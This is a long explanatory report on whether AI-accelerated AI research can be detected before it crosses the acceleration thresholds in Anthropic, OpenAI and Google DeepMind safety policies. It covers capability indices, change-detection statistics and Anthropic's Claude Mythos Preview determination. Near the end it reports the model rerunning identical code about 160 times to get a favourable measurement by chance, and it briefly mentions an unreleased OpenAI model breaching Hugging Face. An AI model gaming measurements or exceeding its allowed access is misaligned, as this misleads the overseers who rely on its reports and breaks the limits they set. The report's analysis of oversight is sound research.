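# Whether an acceleration of AI research can be detected before it crosses a safety threshold

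## What acceleration thresholds say and what early detection would mean

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, such as writing training code, running experiments, diagnosing failed training runs and choosing what to try next. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, have each published a safety policy that covers the risks of this work. Each policy contains an acceleration threshold, which the company crosses when AI speeds up AI progress by a certain factor. Anthropic and OpenAI state the factor, and Google DeepMind leaves it open. Once a company crosses its threshold, its policy calls for tighter security, closer oversight of its models or, in one case, a halt to development.

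The pace of AI progress shows in finished models, which take months to build. A company may therefore learn that it has crossed an acceleration threshold only when it is already using the systems it meant to prepare for. How much earlier anyone could detect the acceleration depends on what the thresholds measure and what counts as detection.

### The feedback loop

These thresholds reflect a worry about a feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems become better and faster at AI research, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single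 leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. The loop would run fastest in software, because a company can put a new model to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

Such a loop need not keep accelerating, because each advance tends to take more research effort than the one before it. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments and data for training, and some tasks may be hard to automate. A large training run can take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues use a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort, to describe whether growth in research labour outpaces the increasing difficulty of the problems. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is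 below 1, continues at a constant pace if *r* is exactly 1 and accelerates if *r* is above 1. The paper relies on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

Both conditions are very uncertain. The data behind *r* are thin, and the evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stall the loop is mixed. No company has automated all of its research, either. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. If the loop did take hold, companies and governments would have less time to find out what each new model can do, and people who no longer did the research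 themselves could lose the skill to spot problems in it.

### Effective compute and what "double" means

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model. Better algorithms get the same result with less of it, so effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains a worked example. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double that pace, one year brings as much progress as two normal years, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth.

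Doubling the pace therefore squares the yearly growth factor. A year of 18-fold growth would be a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, even though 18 is twice the normal factor of 9. Effective compute doubles roughly every 3.8 months in a normal year and every 1.9 months at double the pace.

On the same figures, if AI speeds up research but not the supply of chips, compute still grows threefold in a year. For effective compute to grow 81-fold, algorithms would then have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. AI would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. These figures are illustrative, and effective compute is only a convenient stand-in, since Anthropic defines the threshold by "AI aggregate capabilities", meaning what the models can do.

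The pace of progress differs from researcher productivity, the amount each researcher gets done. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its change log that readers could take version 3.0 of the policy, from February, in either sense. Version 3.1, from April, made clear that "doubling" refers to capabilities. A footnote in the current version explains that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. If a researcher spends half of a project working and half waiting for experiments to finish, and AI doubles the speed of the work but not the waiting, the project takes three-quarters of the time, a speed-up of 1.33. A company's staff could therefore produce twice as much code while the company was still well short of an acceleration threshold. The pace could also double with no change in productivity if the company bought far more chips.

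### The wording at the three companies

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The first is if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that Anthropic "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in aggregate capabilities and that automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

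The verb "expect" matters most for early detection because it lets Anthropic declare the threshold met based on a forecast, before any model has shown the new pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports, from the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic did this in November 2026.

To judge whether progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic compares the new rate with two others: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest extended rate it has actually seen without them. "Extended" means over at least three model generations, so one unusually good model cannot set the baseline. Anthropic sets no minimum for how long the doubled rate has to last. It also has to decide when AI contributions became "significant", because progress after that date no longer belongs in the baseline. If it picks too late a date, some AI-driven progress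 is counted in the baseline and the doubling becomes harder to reach.

Anthropic aims to exclude a doubling caused by more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. The standard of proof is low, since automation need only be a "plausible" cause. But the automation must also be of a kind that makes even greater acceleration likely if the trend continues, so the condition still depends on the loop.

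OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches High when it raises productivity as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI defines it by either of two signs. The leading indicator, which is expected to move before the pace of progress does, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator, which moves only after the pace has changed, is an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is making the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. Critics have faulted parts of this wording. OpenAI's lagging indicator is set at five times the old pace,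 compared with twice the old pace for Anthropic's threshold. In the units of Anthropic's example, five times the pace would mean effective compute growing 9⁵-fold in a year, or about 59,000 times.

Google DeepMind's current text is version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" (machine-learning research and development) when Google's use of it to speed up AI development has resulted in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google doesn't quantify "substantially" or specify which period "historical" covers. A model reaches "automation level 1" when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. As evidence for either level, Google may use its own record of speeding up research alongside tests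 of the model, reasoning that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into this use of its models than Google does.

Google sets an alert threshold below each of these levels to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. The April edition also introduced lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner, according to the update at the end of *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). However, the tracked level in this domain concerns a model's ability to evade oversight, not the pace of research.

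These definitions may not last long. Anthropic's version 3.4 appears to be its latest, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, found that Google's version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. The decision followed a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model, and signs that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the existing framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage of development, but OpenAI does not appear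 to have published a replacement for the April 2025 text by then. The High and Critical definitions for self-improvement stand until it does.

### Three meanings of "detected before"

People who argue about whether a company could detect an acceleration before it crosses a threshold may have quite different achievements in mind.

One kind of early detection is a forecast, made before the company trains a model, that this model or the next one will push the pace of research over the threshold. It relies on the evidence available then, such as the trend in earlier models, the compute the company has ordered, and how well current AI systems do research. The word "expect" in Anthropic's threshold allows for a forecast, and Google's alert thresholds require a short-range one. Nobody can check a forecast when it would be most useful, and a company that acts on a wrong one delays its work unnecessarily.

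A company might instead notice the change while it is under way, as AI systems take over more of the research or training methods improve faster than planned, before there are enough finished models to establish a new trend. OpenAI's leading indicator is of this kind, because the research agent would already exist and OpenAI could test it before it affected the next generation of models. Chan and colleagues want governments to collect such signs, including the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Companies hold most of these data and use their new systems internally first, so an outsider could miss the change altogether.

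Confirmation comes last, once there are enough models to show that the pace changed and by how much. OpenAI's lagging indicator and Google's acceleration level are both tests of this type, and Google's describes a model that has already caused the acceleration. The detection delay is the time between a real change of pace and when the data can confirm it. Confirmation is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, but it cannot come before the threshold it confirms has been crossed. A confirmed doubling, which is Anthropic's threshold, could still serve as a forecast for OpenAI's fivefold threshold.

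### How early is early enough

A warning helps only if it gives the company enough time to put its safeguards in place before AI research crosses the threshold. How much time the company needs depends on what it has committed to do.

| Threshold | What the company's policy calls for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Ambitious security research projects; logs and analysis of all critical AI development work; systematic checks of its models' behaviour; in-house attacks on its own safeguards that beat its public bug bounty; risk reports with outside review. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of all competitors, delay until it has a strong safety argument |
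| OpenAI, High | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Security level 3 on a scale from the research institute RAND; a reviewed safety case before external release or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation level 1 | Security level 4 on the same scale; the same safety case |

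Some of these measures take months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives dates for one item in the table, the in-house attacks on safeguards. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026 and completed it on 6 October, seven and a half months later and ahead of its January 2027 target. The goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Other measures can move faster if a company pauses development to wait for them. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, at the end of November, Anthropic announced it had delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The delay gave Anthropic more time for work already under way, so six weeks doesn't indicate how long such safeguards take to build from scratch.

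Anthropic's example is in units of effective compute, which grows about fourfold in seven and a half months at the normal pace of 9-fold a year. An alert that goes off when a company is a fourfold gain short of its threshold would leave just about enough time for that one project at the normal pace, but less than four months if the pace had already doubled. A fixed margin of capability therefore gives less time when progress accelerates, which is the situation it is there for. Google has provided for this to some extent. It may run its early-warning tests more often, or move its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer has become too small. But Google would have to know the rate of progress to do so, and that rate is in doubt.

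OpenAI deals with the problem by starting to prepare earlier. It says it has a High level because Critical will require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and it wants to have made significant progress on these by the time it reaches High. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that governments should prepare measures beforehand and activate them as the evidence comes in, because progress in a runaway loop would be too fast for normal policymaking.

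A late signal would do less damage at OpenAI's Critical level, where the response is a halt, because stopping needs far less preparation than building a safeguard. It would still do some damage. If OpenAI had only the lagging indicator, it would have to see the fivefold pace last for several months before halting, and it would produce roughly one new generation of models in each of those months.

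## Why a change of pace shows late in capability scores

Measuring the pace of progress requires putting models from different years on one scale and checking whether their scores have started to rise faster. No single test covers enough years, because tests that were hard in 2023 are too easy for 2026 models. Strong new models also appear only every month or two, and it takes several to tell a lasting change of pace from one unusually good model.

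### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models. Once the best models score close to 100%, it can no longer separate a good model from a better one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Anthropic runs its own version, the AECI, mostly on internal benchmarks. The testing organisation METR used Anthropic's version when it assessed the company in November 2026, according to the website Globaia.

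The idea comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers, even if the students sat different papers. Ho and colleagues treat models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. The score they expect model m to get on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. Between five and six units above, the score rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so a benchmark that is easy for a model gives almost no information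 about how capable the model is.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Models scored on both an older and a newer benchmark linked the two. The newest models are the hardest to place, because few benchmarks are difficult enough for them. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, to 150. A rise of 15 points is three-quarters of the gap between them.

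The slope ratio is the recent yearly rise in the score divided by the earlier yearly rise. It is meaningful only if a point represents the same gain at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Changing the unit doesn't change the ratio, but stretching the top of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the spacing of the index comes from modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same gain as going from 85 to 100. According to the post, people also write new benchmarks in response to new models, so two measures could show the same false acceleration and seem to confirm each other.

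Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so equal steps up the scale correspond to roughly equal multiplications of compute. This is some evidence that the scale's spacing is meaningful. But a single score doesn't show differences between skills. In the same data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that tests image understanding. A company that shifted its focus to the skills that count most in the index would appear to speed up.

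### Two lines and a ratio

Epoch AI keeps only the models that set a new record when they came out and plots their scores against time. It fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, the date when the trend's slope may change. To choose the breakpoint, it tries 5,000 possible dates, finds the best pair of lines for each, and keeps the date with the smallest total error. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

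Suppose the old pace is 15 points a year and a record-setting model arrives every two months, each scoring 2.5 points higher than the last. If the pace doubles, the first model after the change lands 2.5 points above the old trend, the second 5 points above it and the third 7.5. If instead the developers have one breakthrough worth an extra 2.5 points and then return to the old pace, the first model still lands 2.5 points above the old trend, and so do the second and third.

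After one release, a one-off breakthrough and a lasting change of pace look the same, with a slope ratio of 2 in both cases. After two releases, the scores differ by 2.5 points, which is not much more than the error in a score. The difference becomes clear only after about a year, when a line fitted to that year's models would give a ratio of about 1.1 for the breakthrough and still 2 for the lasting change.

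Not knowing when the change happened makes it harder to detect. Two lines with a free breakpoint always fit at least as well as one line, and the fitting procedure can place the break wherever random scatter makes the last stretch look steep. Ho and colleagues ran a similar procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, and it still found one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the data's noise and time span. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

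The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, a score of 161.7 with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, which is as wide as nearly five months of progress at 15 points a year. Scores also shift when Epoch re-estimates the index, and the benchmarks behind it change. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions at once. Between Epoch's data from December 2025 and its data from September 2026, GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3 while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1. The two models swapped places, which matters because the trend lines count only models that set a record.

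Even an accurate score that is above trend may not indicate a lasting acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists other reasons why Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of trend. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind competitors on the index. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which brings future capabilities forward but can't be repeated every time. Todd thought these explanations more plausible than a lasting acceleration and wanted to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

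### False alarms against delay

Statisticians have studied this problem since the early days of factory quality control, when the task was to notice that a machine had gone out of adjustment. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reviews the theory. Any detection rule can be made faster by having it react to smaller departures from the old pattern, but it will then raise more false alarms.

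A standard rule, called CuSum (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total of the evidence. For each new observation it takes the logarithm of how much more likely that observation would be after the change than before it, and adds this to the total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the average delay of this rule is about

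delay ≈ ln(steps between false alarms) ÷ information per step

and that no other rule can do better when false alarms are very rare. The information per step is the average amount of evidence that each observation adds once the change has happened. If the observations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the change moves their mean by d, this is d² ÷ 2s². Doubling the noise therefore makes the delay four times as long. Making false alarms rarer costs less, because only the logarithm of their spacing counts.

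In the example above, the old pace is 15 points a year, or 2.5 points per two-monthly release, and a doubled pace is 5 points per release. The shift d is therefore 2.5. The standard deviation of each gain is assumed rather than measured to be 2 points, and the allowed false alarm rate is one in 60 releases, or one in ten years. The information per release is then 6.25 ÷ 8, or 0.78, and ln(60) is 4.09. The delay is 4.09 ÷ 0.78, or about 5 releases, which takes around 10 months. Because progress runs at double speed during the delay, the alarm comes after about 21 months' worth of progress at the old rate. On the figures in Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow nearly 50-fold in that time.

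In this example, each point of gain above 3.75 adds 0.625 to the running total, and each point below subtracts the same amount. A single gain of 6 points, about the size of the largest jump between record-setters in Epoch's data since September 2024, adds 1.4, a third of what the alarm needs. If the following gains go back to 2.5 points, the total returns to zero two releases later. Detection is delayed because larger gains have to repeat before they trigger the alarm, which prevents one-off jumps from triggering it.

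| Assumed standard deviation of each gain | Delay if the pace doubles | Progress in that time, at the old rate | Formula's result if the pace rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.3 releases (2.6 months) | 5 months | 0.1 releases |
| 2 points | 5.2 releases (10.5 months) | 21 months | 0.3 releases |
| 3 points | 11.8 releases (23.6 months) | 47 months | 0.7 releases |

If the pace rises fivefold, each release gains 12.5 points instead of 2.5, and the formula gives a delay of less than one release at all three noise levels. The actual delay is one release, because nobody can detect a change in models before the next model exists. That could take up to two months, equivalent to up to ten months of progress at the old rate. Noise would therefore hardly delay OpenAI's fivefold lagging indicator, compared with the months for which the new pace has to last.

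The delay in detecting a doubling of pace depends almost entirely on the noise level, so the assumed 2 points should be checked against real data. Epoch AI gives recent record-setting models 90% intervals of roughly 2 to 3 points on either side. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 to 2.6 points for the difference between two scores, if their errors are independent. Epoch lists 13 reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. The gains from one to the next averaged 2.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, a little less than the intervals imply. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula gives a delay of about 3 releases, or six months. At the doubled pace, six months brings as much progress as a year did before.

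The formula is rough for delays this short, because it becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared a fuller version of it with simulations of a closely related rule, for a change of one standard deviation. When the chance of a false alarm was 12%, the formula gave a delay of 10.3 steps, compared with 6.9 in the simulations. When the chance was about 6 in a million, it gave 30.2, compared with 27.6. An ideal detector in the example above would therefore probably need 3 or 4 releases rather than 5.

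The formula describes an ideal detector that already knows the old pace, the noise and the size of the change. In practice, all three have to be estimated from the same few models. Some rules for changes of unknown size match the formula's delay, but again only when false alarms are very rare. The formula also treats successive gains as independent, but an overestimated score makes one gain too large and the next too small. A gradual acceleration would take longer to detect than a sudden one, since the first few gains would barely differ from the old ones. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a short summary of the paper by Ho and colleagues, acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than the single break in the paper's simulations.

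That summary also claims that the method can "reliably detect a two-fold speedup within two to three months". This is much faster than in the worked example, mostly because it involves more frequent false alarms. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the formula gives a delay of two and a half months only if a false alarm is allowed about every five months. In the simulations by Ho and colleagues, an eightfold increase in noise made detection only about four times slower, where the formula would predict 64 times. This may be partly because, in noisy data, a chance alarm soon after the real change counts as a detection. Ho and colleagues recommend using their detector alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

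### The change of pace in 2024

Detection methods can be tested on at least one apparent change of pace. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on real scores, it put a breakpoint in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their chosen threshold of 2, so their detector would not have raised an alarm.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers a longer period, with 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It reports that the best score on Epoch's index rose about 90% faster after April 2024. The best-fitting breakpoint is 8 April 2024, when the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85. Both estimates have wide 90% intervals, from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint.

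Epoch also tested whether two lines fit better than one, using two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. It redrew its 17 data points at random 2,000 times, and two lines beat one 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other. This is decent evidence of a change, but Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the scores from before 2023, which partly determine the earlier slope, are highly uncertain.

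The newest model in the analysis came out on 17 December 2025, so Epoch published its finding at least 20 months after the date it gives for the change. The paper by Ho and colleagues also appeared about 20 months after that date. In the meantime the best score had risen from about 127 to 154, and OpenAI had released o1, o3 and GPT-5.

Some of those 20 months passed only because the method was new and nobody had been running it every month. But continuous monitoring might not have detected the change much sooner. The change raised the gain per two months by only about 1.2 points, half the shift in the worked example. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and one false alarm in 60 releases, the formula gives a delay of about 13 releases, or a little over two years. At the same noise level, a doubling is harder to detect when the initial pace is slow.

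Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) returned to the question with more measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to earlier data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It did this for four metrics: the ECI, METR's time horizon (how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time), an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2. The first three sped up. A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best, so Epoch found no acceleration there.

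Epoch offers two explanations for the exception. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools, and developers have not trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a break even if there was one. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The first would mean that the speed-up is narrower than the index suggests, and the second that WeirdML V2 is a weak test of it.

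Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, best described the three metrics that did speed up. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was already almost 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

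The 2024 change was therefore both a jump and a steeper slope. Two lines that must meet at the breakpoint cannot show a jump, so fitting them to the data puts the break earlier or makes the second line steeper. This may be why the earlier analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

Epoch AI says the change "seemingly" came from reasoning models, mainly because of this timing. It notes that developers made several changes within the same few months. They used more computing power to run models as well as to train them, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. Several of the other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch can't tell whether the faster pace is steady or still increasing.

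The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Much of research is hard to check, including choosing which experiment to run next, so a slope ratio near 2 on these metrics could overstate how much models' improvement at research has sped up.

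## The Claude Mythos Preview decision and the delay of one model generation

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether a bend in its capability scores meant that it had crossed its acceleration threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, contains the company's first slope-ratio measurement. The ratio was close to or well above 2, depending on where Anthropic placed the break, but the company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. One of its reasons was a delay that better data cannot remove, because a model's score reflects the help its developers had while building it, whereas the threshold concerns the help the new model will give.

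Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Because it was very good at exploiting security flaws, the company gave it only to selected partners, who use it to find and fix such flaws. That restriction was a separate decision, and Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it.

### A bend of uncertain size

Anthropic's version of the index covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the two sets of scores, so Anthropic warns against comparing its numbers directly with Epoch's. The trend line includes only Anthropic's own record-setting models, each in its highest-scoring configuration.

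It then placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

The higher ratio is based on very little data. Only one model set a record after Opus 4.6, so the later line covers a single two-month step, and its slope depends heavily on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the slope would have been about a third lower and the ratio a little under 3.

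Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain because most benchmarks in the index were too easy for it, leaving few that could help determine its score. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and describes the resulting error bars for Mythos Preview as "quite large".

Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio held. It reports that these tests confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. These statements can both be true if the line bent upwards in every test and only the amount changed. The tests would then support an acceleration without showing that it was a doubling.

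The newest model is always at the edge of the data, so every new model might look like a break from the trend when it comes out, then drift back towards the line as harder benchmarks appear. To test for this, Anthropic also ran a walk-forward analysis, refitting the index as it would have stood at each past release, using only the scores available then. If earlier models had also looked like breaks, the bend at Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic described this check but did not publish its result.

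### One generation behind

Anthropic says of the timing problem that "the measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." The dates of three generations of its models illustrate this.

Anthropic's researchers built Mythos Preview in the months before late February 2026, when the best models available to them were Opus 4.5 and, towards the end, Opus 4.6. If AI sped up that work, the speed-up came from these earlier models. On 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour, Anthropic released an early version of Mythos Preview for internal use, and from then on it could help with research on later models. When Anthropic published the slope six weeks later, the trend line included Mythos Preview's score but no scores from models it had helped to build. Anthropic released the next model of this class on 9 June in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Claude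 Fable 5, with more safeguards, for everyone else.

| Model that might speed up research | Model it could help to build | When its effect could first appear in the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, in internal use from 24 February | Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | Its successor | When the successor comes out |

Mythos Preview had therefore been in use for 15 weeks before the trend line could reflect its influence. The real delay was probably longer, because large training runs take months and Anthropic may have settled much of Mythos 5's design before its researchers had used Mythos Preview for long. In that case, the full effect would appear only in the generation after Mythos 5.

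Noise in the scores adds further delay. Suppose Mythos Preview doubled the pace from Mythos 5 onwards and Anthropic set a new record every two months. With the noise typical of Epoch's data, an ideal detector would need about three records to confirm the doubling. The third would arrive in October, more than seven months after Mythos Preview entered use.

The argument from timing shows that Mythos Preview did not cause the bend, but Anthropic could still have crossed the threshold. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had doubled the pace, the company would have crossed it earlier, with weaker models. Mythos Preview is better at research than either of them, so the pace would be unlikely to fall after the new model replaced them. To show that it had not crossed the threshold, Anthropic needed evidence about what caused the bend.

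### Why Anthropic did not count the bend as AI-driven

Besides timing, Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace. The most direct came from interviews, in which the people behind the advances it could identify said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic concedes that this is also the evidence it can least back up in public, because the details would reveal research secrets. It gave external reviewers more information, but its account of external testing reports what testers found about the model's abilities and gives no verdict on where the gains came from. The interviews also depended on researchers noticing how much AI had helped them, and covered only the gains that Anthropic could trace to a cause.

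Anthropic's next reason was that faster researchers do not speed up progress by the same factor. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, since researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. Reaching a doubling this way would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Anthropic did not publish the estimates behind this conversion, but outsiders can substitute their own. Todd used a much lower estimate of the uplift and got an overall speed-up of about 1.2 times. In *Claude Mythos*, a review of the system card, the blogger Zvi was uneasy that staff could become many times more productive without the company having to treat the threshold as crossed.

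The last reason concerns reported breakthroughs. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit. The company acknowledges some selection bias because it looked only at positive claims, so it would have missed any contribution that nobody credited to the model.

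Outsiders can check the argument from timing and redo the productivity calculation with different assumptions. But only Anthropic and its chosen reviewers can examine the interviews and the follow-up of reported breakthroughs, which deal most directly with whether AI caused the bend. The interviews, the productivity estimates and the follow-up all depend on what Anthropic's staff reported, although the company calls its four reasons independent. The argument from timing can't rule out a crossing without the other three.

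### Ruling out and judging

Anthropic wants its threshold to trigger in the early stages of a feedback loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme. The threshold counts only acceleration that AI causes, and the slope ratio can't isolate that, so Anthropic uses the ratio only to rule acceleration out. If capability progress has not sped up, Anthropic can be "reasonably sure" that AI has not accelerated it. If it has, Anthropic investigates whether AI was the cause and whether the pace of progress will rise as a result.

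A steady slope is less reassuring than this suggests. AI could be speeding up research just as slower growth in compute offsets the gain. A real doubling can also stay hidden in the noise for several releases. Because of the one-generation delay, even a perfectly measured slope contains no information about what the newest model will contribute. At best, a steady slope rules out a large and lasting acceleration caused by earlier models.

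In April the slope was not steady, so Anthropic could not use it to rule out that the threshold had been crossed. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "acceleration has been detected." Mythos Preview was also too capable for Anthropic's automated research tasks to be informative, so the company had to rely on its own judgment.

Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes these determinations, reached this view by talking to employees and observing how research was going. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, because the model does very well on the well-defined, checkable tasks that make good formal tests.

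It offered some examples of failures instead. A user found four factual errors in a tutorial Mythos Preview wrote on adapting chip optimisations, some of them after asking the model to check its facts. When another user asked about a rule in one of Anthropic's programming interfaces, the model confidently gave two contradictory explanations. A quick test, which the user had to request, proved the second one wrong. In a performance-tuning task, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeating identical code to get a favourable measurement by chance. Anthropic had several people working for months on problems like these and did not expect better prompting to solve them.

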